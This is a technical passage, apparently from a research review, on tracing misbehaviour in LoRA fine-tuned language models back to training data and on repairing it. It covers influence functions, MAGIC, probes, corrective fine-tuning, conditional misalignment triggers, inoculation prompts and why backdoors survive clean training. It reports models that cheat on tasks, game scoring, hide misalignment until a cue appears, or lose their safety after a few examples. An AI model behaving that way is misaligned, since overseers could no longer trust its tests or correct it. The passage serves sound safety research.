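For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and outputs θx for an input x, with a loss of ½(θx − y)² for a target y. Two good training examples have input 1 and target 1, and a bad one has input 2 and target 8. The average loss is lowest at θ = 3. If φ is the model's output for input 1, then φ = θ and ∇φ = 1. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2.

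| Example | Gradient at θ = 3 | Estimated change if removed | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | +0.33 | +0.4 |
| Good | 2 | +0.33 | +0.4 |
| Bad | −4 | −0.67 | −2 |

The estimate for the bad example is (1/3) × (1/2) × (−4). This correctly ranks the example as having the largest effect, but gives only a third of the effect's true size. The formula keeps the Hessian fixed, but the bad example supplies two thirds of it, so removing that example moves the weight much further than the formula predicts. A single example among thousands rarely contributes such a large share, but removing a large group at once causes the same error.

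Fine-tuning also rarely stops at a true minimum. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats an influence score for a neural network as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining without that example would produce.

### What a small adapter makes affordable

The rank-16 adapter for Gemma-2-9B described earlier has 17.9 million trained values, so at two bytes each, the gradient for one example takes 36 megabytes. A gradient for the whole model would take more than 18 gigabytes. For this reason, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that collects only the adapter's gradients. The Hessian has one row and one column for every trained value, so the full matrix is far too large to compute, even for an adapter.

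Attribution scores computed only from adapter parameters leave out nothing needed to estimate what the fine-tuning run would have done without an example, because the run could change no other parameters. But the scores can't show that a behaviour came from the base model or from an adapter merged earlier. Some fine-tuning example always ranks first, even if none of them caused the behaviour.

Scores also depend on the training step used to compute them. At the first step, when only B changes, every value in A gets an importance of zero, as *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) points out.

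### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, devised an approximation with LoRA in mind. Like several earlier methods, it treats each layer separately and replaces the Hessian with the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient for example i. It also adds a small constant λ to the diagonal, called damping, so that the matrix has an inverse. DataInf's own step is to swap the order of averaging and inverting:

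((1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each matrix on the right has a simple exact inverse:

(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + gᵢᵀgᵢ))

The program therefore needs only dot products between gradients and never has to store a large matrix.

The two sides are not equal. In the toy case, the squared gradients are 4, 4 and 16, and Kwon and colleagues' damping rule gives λ = 0.8. The left side is 1/8.8, or 0.114, and the right side is 0.159, which is 40% too large. With one weight, this error rescales every score equally and doesn't change the ranking, but with many weights it differs between directions and can change the ranking. Kwon and colleagues prove that the error for a layer grows at most with the square of its number of trained values, so this bound is smaller at lower ranks.

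The DataInf paper compares its method with a full computation of the damped formula on RoBERTa-large. At rank 1, on a dataset of paired sentences, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those from the full computation, against 0.50 for a plain dot product of gradients. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the rank rose. On another dataset, DataInf scored 4,500 examples in 13 seconds, while the full computation took more than three hours. With 20% of the labels flipped, DataInf found the wrong ones about as well as the full computation. This suggests it may help find labelling mistakes, but none of these comparisons involved retraining without the suspected examples.

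### Gradient similarity and projection

A cheaper approach drops the Hessian. One training step on example k with learning rate η changes the loss on a test query q by about −η∇ℓ_q·∇ℓₖ. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these effects over copies of the model saved during training:

score = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ_q(θₜ)·∇ℓₖ(θₜ)

LESS applies the idea to LoRA gradients and replaces the dot product with cosine similarity. *Influcoder* (2026), which follows LESS, explains that a dot product gives too much weight to examples with large gradients. This matters for adapters trained on disputed labels, because Steele's contested examples had large gradients.

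Storing the gradients for 6,000 examples takes about 215 gigabytes with the Gemma adapter. LESS and TRAK, a method from 2023, multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving dot products. TRAK then corrects for curvature using these shorter lists, which make the curvature matrix small enough to invert.

EK-FAC keeps more of the curvature. The full fine-tuning gradient for a layer is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error at its output. EK-FAC can therefore approximate the layer's Hessian using two much smaller matrices, one describing how the entries of x vary together and the other describing how the entries of δ do. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the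 method is now a common baseline.

### Differentiating through the training run

The largest improvement came from dropping the assumption that training ends at a minimum of the loss. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat the final model as a function of the weight given to each training example. They apply the chain rule backwards through every training step to compute exactly how φ responds to each weight. To test the method, they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. For Gemma-2B with a LoRA adapter, the correlation was 0.97 when they removed 1% of the data, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

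Quirke and colleagues repeated this kind of test with GPT-2 and 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

For each φ, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training. That is practical for someone investigating a single fault, who can combine many test answers into one φ. MAGIC requires a repeatable training run, so the finished adapter and the data are not enough. It is also less accurate when a larger share of the data is removed, such as 20%, and people cleaning a dataset often want to remove that much.

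Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a rank-32 adapter that had learned about biological hazards. Removing the 10% of training tokens with the highest scores raised the loss on a test of that knowledge by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens.

### Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining

The gains have been smaller for misalignment. Paulo and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then retrained them after removing a fifth of the data. They did 12 runs for each condition. The original adapters gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

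| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Most harmful by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful by WildGuard | about 47% |
| Least influential by EK-FAC | almost 55% |

WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful text, correctly marked all the examples as unsafe, but its finer gradations were little help in identifying which ones mattered most. Influence scores identified them better, and plain cosine similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC. Still, reducing misalignment by five percentage points leaves the model badly misaligned. When an equal amount of good advice was mixed in, WildGuard could easily separate it from the harmful examples, and filtering with WildGuard changed misalignment about as much as filtering with EK-FAC.

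The scores do not transfer well between models. For career and educational advice, some pairs of models ranked the examples in partly opposite orders, while different runs of the same model agreed closely, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Anyone who computes scores on a small model to save money may therefore remove the wrong examples.

Rosser and Lee tested a wider range of filters in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, trained an adapter, then removed half the data and retrained.

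| How they chose the 6,000 to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similar shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the text | 5,837 | 0% |

A probe is a direction in the model's activations that separates examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. The language model did much better than the other methods because the bad examples were easy to recognise. EK-FAC barely improved on random removal, although it removed more bad examples than the activation method did. For a dataset that mixes good and bad examples, the best first step is to have a language model read them. Influence scores are more useful when all the examples look equally bad, or when the harmful ones look harmless.

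### Attribution to a direction

Ordinary influence functions can give high scores to training examples that relate to parts of a bad answer other than the bad behaviour. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied an answer that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The standard method gave high scores to training data about legal terms and tax relief. They then replaced φ with the activation along a direction v that represents the unwanted trait. Removing the examples ranked highest by this new measure reduced the trait more than the standard method did in all four of their misalignment datasets.

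They also showed how this reduces to a much simpler calculation. Dropping the Hessian and the terms that link weights to activations leaves v multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. That gradient roughly reflects the difference between the training answer and the answer the model would have given, so

score ≈ vᵀ(activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

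Leaving out the model's own answer is even faster. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. However, it sometimes failed completely when the training data was only distantly related to the trait, as with incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used a similar method on a fault that nobody had planted. During training on 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, more than using rankings from a language-model judge or an adapted version of LESS. Scoring the data cost about $30 with the probe, $500 with the judge and $320 with LESS. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in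 those pairs, instead of removing them, reduced the behaviour by 78%, which suggests that many of the pairs were mislabelled.

### The case against influence functions

The best-known sceptical study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), tested LoRA adapters. It trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the training example each method ranked highest for a harmful answer was also harmful. With 20 harmless examples, three influence methods, including DataInf, were right 82% to 95% of the time. With 230, they were right 0.1% to 21% of the time. Simply comparing activations was right at least 96% of the time.

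Llama 2 complied with about 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture and 0.5% after training on the harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. But comparing activations did not reliably find them. About half of the 20 examples it ranked highest from the larger mixture were harmful with Llama 2, and 16% with Mistral.

One of Li and colleagues' three explanations is that damping can overwhelm the Hessian of a LoRA model, which reduces the formula to a dot product of gradients. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that EK-FAC did only slightly better than cosine similarity. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy was unstable as training went on, which is a problem because the formula assumes the model is at a minimum of the loss.

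Their third explanation is that changes in weights do not track changes in behaviour, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far. This is the weakest of the three, because two movements of the same length can have very different effects, and influence functions multiply the movement by ∇φ, so they depend on its direction as well as its length.

MAGIC is the strongest reply to the sceptics. It computes the derivative that the other methods approximate and predicts the results of retraining almost perfectly for small removals, so much of the other methods' inaccuracy comes from their approximations. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li et al., 2025) traces behaviour through activations and their gradients instead of through the weights.

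Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained small models with and without the examples that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. Examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern. A top-ranked example that looks harmless may therefore be a ranking mistake or a real indirect cause, and retraining is the only way to find out which.

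### Behaviours with no small set of culprits

Even a perfect method couldn't trace some behaviours to a few training examples, because many examples contribute equally. If the toy case had 3,000 good examples with input 1 and target 0, and 3,000 bad ones with input 1 and target 1, training would give θ = 0.5. Removing one bad example would lower θ by less than 0.0001, and all 3,000 bad examples would have exactly the same influence, so no method could rank them. Removing 600 of them, a tenth of the dataset, would lower θ only to 0.44. Lowering it to 0.1 would require removing about 2,670.

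Real behaviours can survive the removal of more examples because they stop getting stronger once there are enough examples. Lelle's backdoor worked perfectly with 25 poisoned examples. If a dataset had 250 of them, removing any 200 would probably leave the backdoor working, and removing one would have no visible effect. Each example would then have almost no influence by the leave-one-out definition, although together they cause the whole behaviour. Similarly, Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of a bad-advice dataset, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it.

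In other cases, the fine-tuning data only brings out what the base model already learned. Rosser and Lee trained a rank-64 adapter on 25,000 examples to turn a base version of OLMo 3 7B into an assistant, and tried to remove habits such as giving both sides of every question by filtering the examples. Removing the top-ranked 10% generally worked no better than removing a random 10%. The habit of telling users that their feelings are valid persisted, though only about 0.2% of the examples contained such wording. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, though some were weaker.

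Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Filtering reduced it, and training on coding problems did not produce it, but adding the top-ranked examples to the coding problems did. These results suggest testing whether a behaviour has identifiable causes by training an adapter on an unrelated part of the data. If the behaviour still appears, ranking individual examples is unlikely to help.

When many of the examples behind a behaviour come from the same source, it can be easier to look for that source than to trace each example. Goodfire studied preference data with answers written by twenty language models. Removing the data from the four worst models reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%, more than removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs did.

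## What further training on correct examples fixes and leaves

Retraining on cleaned data requires the original dataset, and filtering often removes less of a fault than expected. Most people therefore first try the easier option of training the faulty adapter further on correct examples. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred benign examples could restore alignment in a model with emergent misalignment.

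A GPT-4o model had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of further training on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though health advice is unrelated to insecure code.

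Other measures showed a less complete recovery. All the behaviours in a wider set of misaligned behaviours became rarer, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good examples mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour, while correct examples of the original task do more to reverse what the model learned. They also warn that light fine-tuning may not cure other kinds of misalignment.

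### Which correct examples work

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) reports a controlled comparison using LoRA. Epifano started with rank-1 adapters for Qwen2.5-14B trained on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then trained them for another 107 steps on 1,712 new examples of one of three kinds. A judge model then scored the models' medical advice from 0 to 100.

| Further training on | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical advice |
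|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | about 75 |

The owner of a faulty adapter doesn't need to find the bad examples to repair most of the damage. Training on correct answers to new questions on the same subject worked almost as well as training on corrections of the bad examples, while training on ordinary chat removed only about half of the misalignment. None of the repairs brought the medical advice back to the original model's score of 85.5. Standard multiple-choice medical tests would not have revealed any of this. In related runs, every adapter scored within one point of the original model on those tests, while the judged quality of the advice varied by more than fifty points.

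The subject mattered less in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to build twelve datasets, each with a harmful and a good version. They misaligned a model with one harmful set, merged the adapter into the base weights, and trained a new rank-32 adapter on a good set. Most of the good sets brought misaligned answers close to zero, whichever harmful set had caused them, even though the harmful update was still in the frozen weights.

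Correct answers also help someone who retrains from the original data. Epifano either deleted a random subset of the bad medical examples or replaced their answers with correct ones, then trained a new adapter. With the bad data unchanged, 28.5% of the model's answers were misaligned.

| Share of bad examples changed | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

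Deletion does so little because the remaining bad examples are enough to teach the behaviour, whereas corrections add examples that oppose it. Corrections seem to work because of their correct content, since rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them left misalignment at 29.6%. Epifano saw the same pattern in a model that had learned to game task scoring. Deleting a quarter of the gaming examples had no effect, but replacing them with honest attempts lowered the gaming score from about 63 to 42 out of 100, compared with 21 for the original model.

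### How fast the recovery really is

Some reports of very quick recovery may reflect the form of the correct examples more than their content. When Rao and colleagues realigned their models with good financial advice, misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 examples at either rank. This rapid recovery largely disappeared when they matched the length of the good answers to that of the bad ones. The models may have associated bad advice with short answers, in which case learning to write longer answers would have been enough to hide the misalignment.

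Epifano's results don't have this weakness, because the corrected answers stayed within about 25% of the length of the bad ones, and the ordinary chat examples were of similar length. Recovery after 1,712 examples seems real, but 40 examples are probably too few to rely on. Repair data should match the original answers in length and format, because otherwise the improvement may come from a change in style.

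If an adapter's owner keeps training it on new data, it needs testing after each update, because one repair does not protect it from later bad data. Rao and colleagues showed this with a second round of training on bad advice.

### What dilution hides

The experiments above mostly tested models on plain questions that did not resemble the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also tested questions that did. They began with dilution, which means mixing bad examples with good ones in a single training set. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions.

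Each model answered eight general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 100 times each. It then answered the same questions with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which told it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. This prompt made the questions look a little like the coding tasks in the training data, but did not ask for anything harmful.

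| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Making a tenth of the data ordinary chat hid almost all the misalignment in the plain test, but it remained under the coding prompt. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate there by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment remained even at 5%.

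Misalignment also rose without the exact wording of the system prompt. This happened when the question was part of a web application's code, when there was a note that the user was a Python programmer, and when the answer had to fill in a variable. The bad answers went beyond code to include harmful advice and extreme political views, as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a general tendency to misbehave from a tendency to misbehave when certain features of the training data are present. Learning either one from bad data lowers the training loss. Chat examples contain none of the features of the coding tasks, so they counteract the general tendency but do little about the one tied to code.

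### Poisoned fish recipes

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used good and bad examples that were almost identical in form. They trained models on recipes, 10% to 30% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. The poisonous recipes were all for fish or seafood, and none of the safe ones were.

With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to plain questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

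The result resembles a backdoor, although the data contained no secret phrase. Fish reliably signalled a harmful answer, and the model learned the connection. The same could happen by accident in a dataset where most of the mistakes come from one supplier, concern one product or share one template. The most useful test prompts for a repaired adapter therefore include whatever the known bad examples have in common.

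### Good examples after the bad ones

Dubiński and colleagues also tested the remedy that OpenAI had found effective. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. The rate was about ten times higher under the coding prompt, at 0.41%, and most of those misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

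The remaining 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers, 800 from each of three models. That is far below the 22.3% that remained when the researchers mixed 20% insecure code into the chat data. The amounts of data differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that good examples reduce the behaviour much more when they come after the bad ones. In a mixed dataset, the bad examples keep reinforcing the behaviour until training ends.

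Training on a second public instruction dataset gave a similar result, so the remaining misalignment did not depend on the particular chat data. GPT-4.1 also passed the plain test after 10,000 examples but still gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar result from Anthropic in a much more realistic setting. Researchers there took models that had learned to cheat on tasks and gave them safety training based on human feedback about chat. Misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with tools.

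### Which of these results come from LoRA

The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models in these experiments were trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and Dubiński and colleagues do not state which training method it uses, so those percentages may not apply to a LoRA adapter. The training method can make a large difference. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, they found about ten times as much misalignment with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

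The main experiments showed the same pattern when repeated on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, using LoRA through a training service called Tinker. After training on diluted insecure code, the model seemed aligned on plain questions but gave more misaligned answers under the coding prompt as the share of insecure code rose. Diluted bad advice about computer security had a similar effect when the model was asked to explain things to a complete beginner. After training on insecure code and then on chat, misalignment persisted under the coding prompt even with about 43,000 chat examples.

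The evidence that LoRA adapters can hide misalignment in this way is therefore good, but it comes from one very large model. Epifano definitely used LoRA and found strong recovery, as did Askin and colleagues, but neither tested that recovery with cues designed to bring the misalignment back. Epifano acknowledges this and leaves open whether the repair would survive further training.

### Inoculation prompting

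Another method, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training on the bad examples, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the prompt already accounts for the bad answers, training on them should change the model's general behaviour less.

This works on plain questions, but it can create new triggers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with that prompt while training it on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including an instruction to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this.

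Another experiment mixed 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when the question had the same formatting as the 90 examples. An inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character nearly eliminated this in most training runs. When the researchers gave the model that prompt again, the rate was close to 100%. In some runs, even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters made it call itself Hitler again. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of that prompt had this effect.

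An excuse in the user's request can have a similar effect. GPT-4.1 seemed aligned after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. But when general questions included a note about preparing material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

Two changes to the training data weakened these triggers. In one experiment, models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. In a similar experiment with a rank-32 LoRA adapter on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning behind them.

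Some test prompts push a model towards bad answers even before fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) therefore adjusts its measure of a trigger's strength for the prompt's effect on the original model. In one setup, it found no clear new trigger after this adjustment. Tests of a repaired adapter need the same comparison with the original model. If the adapter is detachable, this only requires running each prompt again with the adapter switched off.

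### Models trained to answer dangerous questions

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of training on narrow data, and it may be easier to reverse than deliberately trained behaviour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, trained four chat models to answer dangerous questions they would normally refuse. With LoRA, 13 examples were enough to seriously weaken the safety of Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. Gemma 2 resisted LoRA and most of the other methods.

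The researchers then tried to repair Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with public safety data, which only partly restored their safety. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, was generally the most effective method. But it did not have the same advantage on models that LoRA had made unsafe, and it noticeably lowered Llama 3.1's scores on general tests. Safety training with LoRA made Gemma 2 less safe in cases where the attack had hardly affected it, so repairing a sound adapter can do harm.

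Zhang and colleagues also alternated harmful and safe training for five rounds on Llama 3.1, using ORPO, a method that combines imitation with comparing pairs of answers. The share of unsafe answers after each repair gradually rose, and general ability declined slightly. The harmful training also became less effective over time. The contrast with Epifano's near-complete recovery after one repair suggests that results from a single cycle may not hold for an adapter that goes through many.

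### Training towards a new moderation policy

Correct examples can also conflict with what the base model already learned. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, studied this at eBay with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first asked each model, without giving it a policy, whether to remove or allow 500 posts with health claims and 500 from a hate speech dataset. They then introduced a more permissive or a stricter policy, either through a system prompt or by training a rank-16 adapter on posts labelled under it.

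Their main measure is the override success rate. This is the share of posts the model originally allowed that it now removes under a stricter policy, or the share it originally removed that it now allows under a permissive one.

| Model and posts | New policy | System prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, health | Permissive | 69.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama, health | Stricter | 10.2% | 45.2% |
| Llama, hate speech | Permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% |
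| Llama, hate speech | Stricter | 48.0% | 21.3% |
| Mistral, health | Permissive | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral, health | Stricter | 67.4% | 49.5% |
| Mistral, hate speech | Permissive | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Mistral, hate speech | Stricter | 58.1% | 11.6% |

LoRA did worse than the system prompt in six of the eight cases, which suggests that training on correct examples can strengthen the old behaviour. Three of the six are weaker evidence, because the researchers ran out of data and trained on little more than 500 examples instead of 1,500. For the permissive health policy, most of those examples were labelled "remove", so the training data pushed the model in the wrong direction.

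The way the override rate is defined explains much of its drop for the stricter hate speech policy. Llama had originally allowed 127 posts, of which 99 were neither hateful nor offensive. The training labels marked those 99 as allowed, but the override rate counts each one the adapter allowed as a failure. With the system prompt, the model removed 24 of the 28 hateful or offensive posts and 37 of the other 99. With LoRA, it removed 22 of the 28 and only 5 of the 99. The adapter therefore followed the policy better than the prompt did, despite its much lower override rate.

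Mistral's result has the same problem. Only 14 of the 86 posts it had originally allowed were hateful or offensive, so an adapter that followed its labels perfectly would have scored 16%. The permissive policies have the opposite problem, because the measure counts removing a post as an error even when the policy says to remove it.

Some of the resistance was real, since under the stricter health policy the system prompt led Llama to remove only 17% of the false claims it had originally allowed. LoRA raised the overall override rate from 10.2% to 45.2%, so training can change behaviour that instructions don't. The study is weak evidence that LoRA strengthens old behaviour, but it is a good reason to be careful with repair data, because a small set of correct examples that nearly all have the same label can teach the model that label instead of the rule.

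### When further training is enough

Further training is a reasonable repair when the fault shows on ordinary inputs, the owner knows roughly what the bad examples looked like, and the repaired adapter passes tests that resemble those examples. It is less suitable when rare failures would do serious harm. A misalignment rate of 0.41% would mean 410 bad answers in 100,000. Dubiński and colleagues chose questions that tend to provoke misalignment, so the rate in normal use would probably be lower, but people usually use an adapter for the task it was trained on. Someone who repairs a coding adapter by training it on general chat will keep sending it coding prompts, which are the most likely to trigger any remaining misalignment.

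Good repair data should therefore include correct examples of the original task, in its original format. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks, which also supports this. A medical tutoring adapter may need good tutoring examples more than good medical ones. It is still uncertain whether such data removes the hidden part. Wang and colleagues repaired their model with secure code but measured its recovery on general questions. Dubiński and colleagues repaired their models with chat and tested them with coding prompts.

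Repair is harder for people who downloaded an adapter and never saw its training data. They can train it on correct examples until it passes every ordinary test, but they don't know which cues to include in the repair data or the tests. A planted backdoor may also remain after the visible faults are gone.

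## Why earlier effects survive later training

Further training changes an adapter only in response to the model's errors on the new examples, so an earlier fault can survive in several ways. Correct examples may give no gradient that affects the fault, or the changes they cause may be too weak to outweigh it. They may also suppress a behaviour without removing the model's ability to produce it. Some researchers also believe that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. Which explanation applies affects practical decisions, such as whether to continue training a faulty adapter or start a new one.

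### When correct examples give no gradient

In full fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer is the output error times the input, δxᵀ, so a step on a correct example with input x changes the layer's response to any other input t by

ΔWt = −ηδ(xᵀt)

The last factor is the dot product of the two inputs. Suppose a trigger adds t to the layer's input, and every correct input is orthogonal to t. The dot product is then always zero, so the response to the trigger does not change, however long the training lasts.

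Continued training of a LoRA adapter works differently. The adapter's response to t is sBAt. A step on x changes A by −ηsBᵀδxᵀ, which has no effect on t because it again leads to the factor xᵀt. But the step also changes B, by −ηsδ(Ax)ᵀ, and this changes the response to the trigger by

sΔB(At) = −ηs²δ(xᵀAᵀAt)

Two orthogonal inputs can stop being orthogonal after multiplication by A. At rank 1, Ax and At are single numbers, so the change in B from training on x also changes the adapter's output on the trigger t, unless one of those numbers is zero.

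For example, suppose a rank-1 adapter has two inputs and one output, the score for a harmful answer. The correct input is (1, 0), which should score 0, and the trigger is (0, 1). Suppose also that s = 1, η = 0.5, and bad training has left B = 1 and A = (0.5, 1).

| | B | A | Score for correct input | Score for trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| One LoRA step | 0.875 | (0.25, 1) | 0.22 | 0.875 |
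| Many LoRA steps | 0.83 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.83 |
| Many full fine-tuning steps | – | – | 0 | 1 |

LoRA training slightly weakens the response to the trigger, although no training example contains the trigger. Once the correct input scores zero, there is no error left and B stops decreasing, so the response keeps 83% of its strength. If the correct input's target score had been 1 instead, the first step would have raised B to 1.125 and strengthened the response to the trigger.

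*InfLoRA* (Liang and Li, 2024) uses the same relation to stop a vision model from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. (The paper swaps the letters A and B.) The method gives each task a new adapter, chooses the rows of A to be at right angles to the directions that earlier tasks used, and then freezes A. Changes to B then have almost no effect on the earlier tasks. Someone trying to remove a backdoor would want the opposite, an A that responds to the trigger, but choosing one requires knowing the trigger.

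A new adapter starts with a random A, so its first training steps change the model's response to a backdoor trigger in a random way. At rank 16, the effect on an input at right angles to the training input is typically about a quarter of the effect on the training input, and is as likely to strengthen a backdoor as to weaken it. Longer training may remove this effect. In *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, Xu, Min and colleagues (2026) proved that, for linear classifiers trained with a penalty on the size of B and A, the best new adapter has no effect on earlier inputs when the new inputs are at right angles to them. They offer this as a reason why LoRA forgets little, but it would also protect a backdoor in the frozen weights.

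Real inputs are rarely at exact right angles to each other, and a transformer has many layers, so the gradient that reaches a trigger is more likely to be small than zero. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) examined fine-tuning on clean data as a defense against four kinds of backdoor attack. Even after fine-tuning on all the available clean samples, the models often stayed in a region of parameter space where the backdoor still worked, because training only lowered the loss on clean inputs. This may also help explain why conditional misalignment survives training on ordinary chat.

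*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that, for a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards in every direction), enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor, and a larger learning rate speeds this up. The theorem does not apply to the example above, because the loss on the correct input does not depend on the weight for the trigger and is therefore flat in that direction.

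Weight decay, which shrinks every trained weight slightly at each step, would supply the missing curvature, but it acts very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, it shrinks a weight by 0.1% over a thousand steps. In LoRA training, weight decay acts on B and A but not on the frozen weights, so it can't remove a fault already merged into the base model.

### Updates too weak to outweigh a backdoor

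A new adapter could also suppress a backdoor in the base model without changing the poisoned weights, by raising the correct answer's score enough to outweigh the trigger's effect. Luong and Chen calculate how strong the adapter would have to be for a single linear layer that scores each possible label.

Let c be a list with 1 for the correct label, −1 for the label that the backdoor produces and 0 for all others. For a triggered input x′, the margin between the two labels is then

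margin = c·Wx′ + s(c·BAx′)

A negative margin means that the backdoor wins. All inputs have length one, |c| is the length of c, and σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and BA. Three fractions describe the situation:

- ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor in the frozen weights, so that c·Wx′ = −ρ_bd|c|σ_pre.
- ρ_cl is how strongly the adapter favours the correct label on the same input without the trigger, x, so that c·BAx is at least ρ_cl|c|σ_Δ.
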